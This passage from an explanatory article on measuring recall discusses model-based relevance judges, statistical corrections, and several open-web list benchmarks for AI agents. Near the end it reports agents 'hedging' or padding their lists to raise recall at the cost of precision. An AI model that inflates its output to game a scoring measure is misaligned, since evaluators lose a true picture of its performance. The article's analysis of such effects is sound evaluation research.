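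If a model judge and a search system miss the same relevant items, those items are missing from both the numerator and the denominator of measured recall. Suppose the judge fails to recognize 300 of the invented collection's 1,000 relevant items, perhaps emails that refer to a bridge only by its job number, and a search system that uses a similar model ranks the same 300 too low. If the system finds 350 of the other 700, its recall is 35% but is measured as 50%. Another system that found 100 of the 300 would get no credit for them. Adding more model judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Maik Fröbe and colleagues (2025), cited in *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, found that model judges agree with one another more than with people.

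### Dividing the work

Soboroff makes an exception for a judge that has more information than the systems it scores, for example because it has learned from human labels for the same queries. *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (Otero and Parapar, 2026) uses this idea. People judge the top three documents of every run, and a model that can draw on those labels judges the documents at ranks four to ten.

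They tested the scheme by checking which pairs of systems differed significantly under the hybrid labels and under the full human ones. The table gives the agreement as a Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every decision matches and about 0 for chance:

| Labels | Deep learning 2019 | Deep learning 2020 | TREC-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only, top 3 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| People, plus a model without examples | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
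| People, plus a model shown relevant examples (best result) | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

Without examples, the model's labels were worse than leaving the documents unjudged. With examples, they helped on the short passages of the deep learning tracks but still did harm on TREC-8, whose long documents quickly fill the prompt. Otero and Parapar therefore had one model write a description of relevance for each topic from the human labels and a second model apply it, which worked better than examples, especially on TREC-8. The judge was small (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters), so a stronger model might require less guidance.

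The hybrid schemes at TREC 2024 saved work without improving accuracy. When UMBRELA removed the passages it graded 0 before people saw the pool, the judges read about 40% fewer passages, but the resulting rankings agreed with UMBRELA's no better than fully manual ones did. Each scheme used different queries, so the comparison is rough. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (*LLMs as Assessors*, 2026) asked models to highlight the relevant passages in Wikipedia articles, as human judges had done, and concluded that models can greatly reduce the human work but cannot replace the judges.

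### Counting relevant items with an imperfect judge

All these schemes label pooled items, and the relevant items that the pool missed lie outside it. An evaluator who wants absolute recall has to send the model into the remainder, where even a good judge can ruin the count. Suppose people have judged the 800 pooled items of the invented collection, and a model labels the other 99,200. It accepts 90% of the relevant items and wrongly accepts 1% of the irrelevant ones:

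| Unread items | Number | Accepted by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 600 | 540 |
| Not relevant | 98,600 | 986 |
| Total | 99,200 | 1,526 |

Adding the 400 known relevant items gives an estimated R of 1,926, so A's estimated recall is 300 / 1,926, or about 16%, instead of 30%. The judge labels about 99% of the unread items correctly, yet almost two thirds of those it accepts are irrelevant. That share depends on how the false-acceptance rate compares with the prevalence, which is 0.6% here. At a false-acceptance rate of 0.1%, the judge would accept only 99 irrelevant items and A's estimated recall would be 29%.

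B's recall would appear to be 240 / 1,926, or 12%, but the ranking does not change because A would still be ahead by the same ratio. A high tau is therefore not evidence that the count is accurate.

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. If the judge labels N items and accepts L of them, accepts a share s of the relevant ones and wrongly accepts a share f of the rest, and X is the true number of relevant items, then

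L = sX + f(N − X)

and therefore

X = (L − fN) / (s − f)

Here that gives (1,526 − 992) / 0.89, or 600, which is exactly right. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect screening tests.

The correction is sensitive to errors in the false-acceptance rate because it subtracts one large number from another. If the true rate is 1.5% but the evaluator assumes 1%, the judge accepts 2,019 items and the formula gives about 1,150 missed items instead of 600. If the true rate is 0.5%, the estimate is about 46, and A's recall appears to be 67%. If the true rate is below about 0.46%, the estimate is negative. An error in s changes the estimate much less. If the judge accepts 80% of the relevant items instead of the assumed 90%, the estimate is 533.

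Evaluators cannot take f from published error rates. Those rates come from pools, where the irrelevant items are ones that search systems ranked highly, and a model probably accepts fewer of the obviously irrelevant items in the remainder. The rates also depend on the human judge used as the reference. Models accept more items than people do in some tests and fewer in others. On the 27 queries at TREC 2024, UMBRELA gave grade 2 or 3 to about 110 passages per query, while people gave those grades to 84. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of the Bing method in which the model rejected 44% of the documents and TREC's judges rejected 33%. In *It Takes Two to Probe*, o3 accepted 65% of the pairs that an expert accepted, and 83% of its acceptances were right, so it undercounted the relevant pairs by about a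 fifth. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but evaluators still have to measure f on their own collection.

Measuring f to within a tenth of a percentage point with a random sample would require people to label about 27,000 irrelevant items from the remainder. The estimate of missed items would still be uncertain by about 110 either way. Estimating the missed items directly from a random sample would give the same precision with about 16,000 labels and no model.

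A better plan is to have the model sort the items and have people judge a sample from each pile. Soboroff suggests something similar in a footnote, a second round of human judging on a classifier's output to estimate its errors. With 2,000 judgments, people could read 500 of the 1,526 items the model accepted and 1,500 of the 97,674 it rejected. They would expect to find about 177 relevant items in the first sample, which scales up to 540 in the full pile, and one in the second, which scales up to 65. The standard error of the estimated number of missed items is about 70, compared with 170 for a simple random sample of the same size. The estimate is right on average however bad the model is, because people supply all the labels used in it. A worse model only makes it less precise.

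The rejected pile is still the weak point. There is a 40% chance that none of the 1,500 items sampled from it are relevant, in which case the evaluator could conclude only that the model had rejected fewer than about 195 relevant items.

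## Open-web list tasks with no fixed corpus

Sampling the items that a search did not return requires a list of those items, and the open web has no such list. People now ask AI agents, which are language models that run their own searches and open pages, to "find all" the songs by an artist or all the trials of a vaccine. An evaluator cannot randomly sample the web's pages to see what the agent missed. Random pages would not help much anyway, because the items are songs or trials, and an agent may have to combine information from several pages to identify one.

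The set also changes over time. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) gives the example of a question about low-cost airlines flying in Korea, which has a definite answer (nine) only when it specifies a date, June 2026. One item can also have several names. If a scoring program does not recognize "Gangwon Chuncheon" and "Chuncheon, Korea" as the same place, the agent loses credit for a correct item and is also marked as returning a wrong one.

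### The "list all" paradox

Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* that if a list is hard for an agent to complete, it is also hard for the annotators who write the answer key, because they search the same scattered sources and can't tell when the list is complete. The key will then lack some correct items, so an agent is marked wrong for finding them and can get full marks without them.

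Their pilot question was whether the virtual singer KAF had ever hosted a radio show and, if so, which show had the most episodes. One annotator concluded that KAF had never hosted one, and another found a short series. A later audit found several series with many more episodes. Wu and colleagues add that agreement between annotators is weak evidence of completeness, because non-experts tend to miss the same things. In the invented collection, an answer key compiled from the results of systems A and B would count all 280 of system C's new finds as errors.

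The paradox applies to fixed answer keys. Finding an item may take hours, but checking one usually takes minutes, so an evaluator can check every answer missing from the key and add the correct ones. This corrects precision, but measured recall will still be too high, as with any pool. Benchmark makers usually skip this checking so that a program can do the scoring. Instead, they have looked for tasks that come with a usable key, and the meaning of "recall" depends on where the key comes from.

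### Questions tied to a dated source

One solution is to ask only questions for which some authority has already fixed the full list of answers. In *DeepSearchQA*, Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) had experts write 900 questions in 17 fields and tie them to dates or fixed sources. One question is which countries, according to World Bank data for 2023, had a population between 1 and 2 million, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%. Three reviewers researched each question without seeing the proposed answer. When a reviewer disagreed with that answer, the team worked out which of the two was wrong, and dropped the question if it was ambiguous.

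Recall here is the share of the items meeting the conditions, according to the source, that a system returns. A reviewer can check every row of the World Bank's table, so this is close to absolute recall.

Gupta and colleagues use a language model to match answers to the key, so that different names for one item count as the same. They score each question by F1, the F measure with equal weight on precision and recall. They also sort the answers into four groups. These are some of the scores from January 2026:

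| System | Exactly right | Some items missing | Complete, with wrong extras | Nothing right | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 Pro, high reasoning | 65.2% | 12.6% | 8.1% | 14.1% | 79.0% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 23.9% | 11.7% | 20.1% | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0% | 21.2% | 4.2% | 50.7% | 40.2% |

The leading agent stopped too early about as often as it went on too long. Some of the questions have a single answer, for which F1 can only be 1 or 0, so the F1 scores don't measure only list-making.

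The drawback of this design is that it leaves out the lists whose completeness is most in doubt, such as KAF's radio shows, for which nobody has published a table. A question that names its source is close to a database query whose tables are on different websites. The answer key can also go out of date if a source disappears or its publisher revises old figures. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and say that such benchmarks need periodic review.

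### Tables compiled by people or agents

WideSearch (Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on lists whose membership is not fixed in advance. According to Jeong, it has 200 hand-built tables. The agent has to find all the members of a set, such as the teams in a league, and fill in several facts about each. Wong and colleagues report that cross-checking made the tables nearly perfect, but Wu and colleagues doubt this because the annotators may have made the same omissions.

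Scores on WideSearch were still moderate in late 2026. In *WEB$HELL*, an October paper on how agents read web pages, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran several agents built on GPT-5.6-Luna on 100 WideSearch questions. Those designed for searching had an average item-level F1 of 65.8%. Adding a full browser raised this only to 66.0%, although the agent read almost four times as much text.

Jeong used language models instead of hand-building to make a Korean version, Ko-WideSearch, with 228 tables and 4,262 rows. An agent compiles each table by searching the web. A second agent then compiles the list of rows from the question alone, and Jeong keeps the table only if the two lists are similar enough. The facts in each row are also looked up a second time, and columns whose values don't match are dropped.

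Recall here is the share of the rows in the compiled table that the tested agent also found. Jeong reports it as part of an F1 score, alongside stricter scores for complete rows and complete tables:

| Model | F1, finding the members | F1, whole rows correct | Tables entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | 53.7% | 19.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.1% | 52.9% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.4% | 45.0% | 12.3% |
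| GPT-5.4-nano | 66.6% | 15.9% | 5.7% |

Jeong concludes that agents find the right items but get their details wrong. One of the hardest questions requires listing the governors elected in each of Korea's 17 provinces in two successive elections, with their ages and vote shares. An agent that lists all 34 winners but gets one age wrong receives no credit for that row. More searching did not help. Qwen3.6-35B made 66 tool calls per table, compared with 33 for GPT-5.5, and scored 16% on whole rows.

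The high scores for finding members partly reflect how Jeong chose the tables. The check removes a set if two agents return different lists for it, and such sets may be the ones that are hard to complete. The remaining sets are mostly ones that agents can list reliably, and sports seasons make up 30 of the 45 hardest tables. Agreement between two similar searchers also does not show that they found everything, because their overlap can at best give a minimum for the number of members both missed. A native speaker audited a sample of the tables, but Jeong did not measure how much several people would agree on them.

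### The reference lists of published reviews

Experts have already compiled thousands of reference lists. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models and the 3,815 papers that the survey writers had sorted into categories, an average of 53 per survey. It gives agents the topic of each survey and counts how many of these papers they find. The best of seven agents, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 20.9% and a precision of 29.3%.

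Recall here means agreement with the choices of one group of authors. A survey's authors leave out many relevant papers, for lack of space or because another paper makes the same point. If an agent lists one of these, it counts as an error, even if a different team of experts would have cited it. Comparing two surveys of the same topic by different teams would show how much expert lists overlap, and so how high a good searcher could be expected to score. Without such a comparison, 20.9% could be a poor result or a fairly good one.

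Time also affects precision. The answer key stops at the survey's publication date, but Zhang and colleagues count everything an agent lists, so even an excellent paper published a year later counts as an error.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies of one question, provide a better answer key because their authors try to include every study that meets written criteria. For *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) collected 422 meta-analyses from Nature Portfolio journals. They looked up the included studies in PubMed, a database of medical literature, and built a fixed corpus of 140,585 articles from these studies and related ones. They matched about 68% of the included titles for the 86 meta-analyses in the test set. Recall is therefore the share of the matched studies that a system finds, and returning an eligible study that a meta-analysis overlooked counts as an error.

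Xie and colleagues trained a search model for the task, and its top 200 articles contained 91.7% of the matched studies on average. Language models then read these articles' titles and abstracts and wrote a report listing the studies to include. The final lists had a recall of only 51.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 51.0% for GLM-5.1 and 48.4% for GPT-5.4.

When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only the matched studies, its reports still listed just 48.0% of them, and eight of the 86 reports listed none, so search failures do not explain the missing half. Final recall in MetaSyn therefore depends mostly on whether the model selects the same studies as the original reviewers, who could consult the full text when an abstract was inconclusive.

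On this corpus, removing articles published after the year in which the reviewers stopped searching raised recall in the top 20 from 53.5% to 66.4% and precision from 34.0% to 43.9%. The later articles had taken up places in the results but could not count as correct because the answer key did not include them.

Questions that people normally answer on the web can also be tested on a fixed corpus. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built one for *BrowseComp-Plus*, starting from 1,266 hard questions that each have a single answer. They had o3 find pages supporting each answer, and 14 students spent more than 400 hours checking them. With misleading pages added, the corpus has 100,195 documents. GPT-5, paired with a strong search model, answered 70.1% of the questions correctly and retrieved 79.0% of the supporting documents.

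Recall here covers only the documents that support one known route to the answer, so other pages that give the same clue may count as irrelevant. The team dropped 436 questions, mostly because neither o3 nor the students could assemble the evidence or because a page would not load. Using a fixed set of web pages makes comparisons repeatable, but the remaining questions are only those whose evidence someone could find.

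### Is a correct but incomplete key enough?

Pooling and checking the answers of several agents gives an answer key that is correct but incomplete, so recall against it is relative recall. *QO-Bench* has a key with the same property, built from mergers, stock listings and other corporate events in a commercial database. It looks for each event in a collection of 22,984 news articles and keeps the 614 events for which three language models agreed that an article reported every required detail. A program then calculates the answers to 785 questions from these events.

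For a plain list, such as all the mergers a company announced in some period, recall against the key is probably higher than recall against all the events in the articles. The key includes only events that three models all recognize in one article. These events are clearly reported, so a search system is also more likely to find them. The makers' argument that recall needs only a correct key would hold for such a list if the key were missing events at random.

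Answer keys miss a larger share of the answers when a question combines events. One question asks which companies were buyers in mergers in both 2012 and 2022, and its key lists two. If a key were built from 60% of the relevant events, and events were missing independently, it would include only 36% of the companies with one merger in each year, because both mergers have to be present.

For some questions, an incomplete set of events makes the answer key wrong. *QO-Bench* includes questions about the earliest stock listing in a quarter and about the number of companies with more than a given number of events. If the event set lacks the quarter's first listing, the key gives the second one, and a system that finds the true answer gets no credit. Missing events can also make counts wrong. The claim that recall needs only correct items therefore fails for these questions, because the items cannot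 be correct unless the event set is complete.

Completeness was not the only difficulty. An ordinary system that answered from passages returned by a search had a recall of 25.2%, and one that first extracted the events into a database reached 37.9%. Even when the researchers gave the model the articles containing the answers, its recall was 52.2% overall and 3.9% on questions like the one about buyers in both years.

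### Hiding a known item in an unknown list

VERITAS, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, works without a full answer key. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that looks random. The code is easy to calculate from the text, but recovering an unknown text from its code is impractical. A typical task is to list all the models that Google has published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and to report the one whose name has a given code. A search engine cannot look up the code, so the agent has to collect names and test them. The evaluator needs to know only the matching item, however many others there are.

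Suppose that the full list has N items, that the agent collects T of them, and that the evaluator has hidden k targets at random places in the list. The agent succeeds only if it finds every target. The chance that it has the first is T / N, the chance that it then also has the second is (T − 1) / (N − 1), and so on. When N is large and k is small, the product is approximately

chance of success = (T / N)^k

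T / N is the agent's recall. System A found 300 of the 1,000 relevant items in the invented collection, so it would have a 30% chance of finding one hidden target, a 9% chance of finding both of two, and a less than 1% chance of finding all of four. With one target, the share of tasks an agent solves estimates its average absolute recall, for the same reason that a random gold set gives an unbiased estimate.

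Wu and colleagues tested the formula with Gemini 3 Pro, using between 1 and 16 targets. The table compares the results with what the formula predicts if every run covers 43% of the list, which is the success rate for one target:

| Targets | Observed success | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| 2 | 32.6% | 18.5% |
| 4 | 29.1% | 3.4% |
| 8 | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 22.1% | almost 0% |

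The researchers write that the results match the formula, but success fell far more slowly than it predicts. The formula assumes that every run covers the same share of the list, whereas actual coverage varied widely. When the researchers asked for the whole list, 22.1% of runs succeeded, the same rate as with 16 targets. If those runs were complete, the others must have covered about 27% on average to produce the overall 43%. Hardly any single run therefore had a recall near the 43% average. This matters to a user who gets one list and wants to know whether it is complete.

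The benchmark's main tasks are harder. In the medium tier, the agent must compile seven lists and find the one that contains the target. GPT-5 solved 27.5% of these tasks, averaged over four attempts at each, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 18.8%. In the hardest tier, where the agent must also look up a further detail about each item, GPT-5 solved 20.0% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 3.3%. Both models date from 2025.

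This task tests some, but not all, of the abilities needed to make a complete list. It still largely tests whether an agent knows when to stop. If the agent could test candidates one at a time, it would know from running the code when it had found the target, so Wu and colleagues let it run only one program. The agent has to decide that it has collected enough names before it finds out whether the target is among them.

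The benchmark leaves out the work of deciding what belongs on the list. An agent is not penalized for testing thousands of wrong candidates, and it never has to settle whether a borderline item counts. It may not even have to search. The answer to one published task is "1.19.5", the version number of a software package, and a program could test all one million three-part version numbers with parts below 100 within seconds. The targets also come from structured sources such as software catalogues and music databases, so the benchmark estimates recall for the kind of list that a database already contains. KAF's radio shows would be a poor subject for it, because an evaluator who cannot list the shows cannot pick one at random.

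### Key facts in long reports

Many agents write a report instead of a list. To score one, evaluators have to turn the ideal report into a list of facts. TREC's retrieval-augmented generation track, in which systems write answers based on passages they have retrieved, does this with "nuggets", an idea from TREC's older evaluations of question answering. A nugget is a short statement of one fact that a good answer should contain. Ronak Pradeep and colleagues automated the procedure for the 2024 track with a tool called AutoNuggetizer:

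1. A language model reads the pooled passages that were judged relevant to the question and compiles a list of facts from them.
2. It marks each fact as vital or merely useful, and the tool limits the length of the list.
3. For each submitted report, a model decides whether the text supports each fact fully, partly or not at all.
4. The score is the share of the facts that the report supports. The strictest version counts only vital facts with full support.

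People can also edit the list or do the matching. Recall is the share of facts selected from the pooled passages that appear in the report. A correct fact found only outside the pool doesn't raise recall, so the measure has the same gaps as the pool.

Missing passages harm recall of facts less than recall of documents, because many passages repeat the same facts. If the 1,000 relevant items in the invented collection mostly repeated 20 facts, the 400 items in the pool would probably contain nearly all of them. The facts most likely to be missing are those that appear in only one or two places. The method is therefore reasonable for judging whether a report covers the main points, but unsuitable for judging whether a lawyer has every file.

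### Long lists and recall

A correct answer raises recall and a wrong one leaves it unchanged, so an agent can never lower its recall by listing more. The invented collection shows how far this can go:

| What the agent lists | Items listed | Relevant | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The results of A | 500 | 300 | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| The results of A and B | 800 | 400 | 40% | 50% | 44% |
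| These and the 2,200 next most promising items | 3,000 | 620 | 62% | 21% | 31% |
| The whole collection | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 2% |

Ranking by recall alone puts the last agent first, although its list is useless. Gupta and colleagues use the term "hedging" for a milder form of this, in which an agent adds doubtful answers in case they are right.

Zhang and colleagues found the pattern when they re-tested their survey task with newer agents:

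| Agent | Papers listed per survey | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (original test) | 35 | 20.9% | 29.3% | 24.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66 | 20.9% | 18.7% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 94 | 23.8% | 13.7% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 171 | 25.1% | 8.0% | 12.1% |

Qwen3.8-Max has the highest recall, but it listed almost five times as many papers as o3 to find about two more of the 53 that the survey authors had cited. The comparison with o3 is rough because the researchers used different instructions in the re-test and o3's recall varied by about three points between runs. The newer agents may also have listed more papers published after the surveys, which would lower their precision unfairly.

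List size also helps to explain low recall. In the MetaSyn tests, the agents GPT-Researcher and OpenDR listed an average of only 5.5 and 4.5 articles per review, while the answer key had an average of 19.5. Even if every listed article had been correct, their recall could not have been much above 30%, and it was 30.3% and 27.2%. The simpler systems, which wrote a report from one fixed set of 200 articles, listed 10 to 13 and reached about 50% recall with similar precision. Recall alone does not show that the two agents stopped too soon.

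Reporting precision and list size beside recall makes padding visible, but an incomplete key also lowers the measured precision of good long lists. Suppose the evaluator's key is the 400 relevant items that A and B found, and an agent lists the 3,000 items in the third row of the table above. The evaluator would calculate a recall of 100% and a precision of 13%, although the true figures are 62% and 21%. Checking a random 260 of the 2,600 answers outside the key should turn up about 22 correct ones. The evaluator could then estimate that the key lacks about 220 items this agent found, and correct the precision to about 21%.
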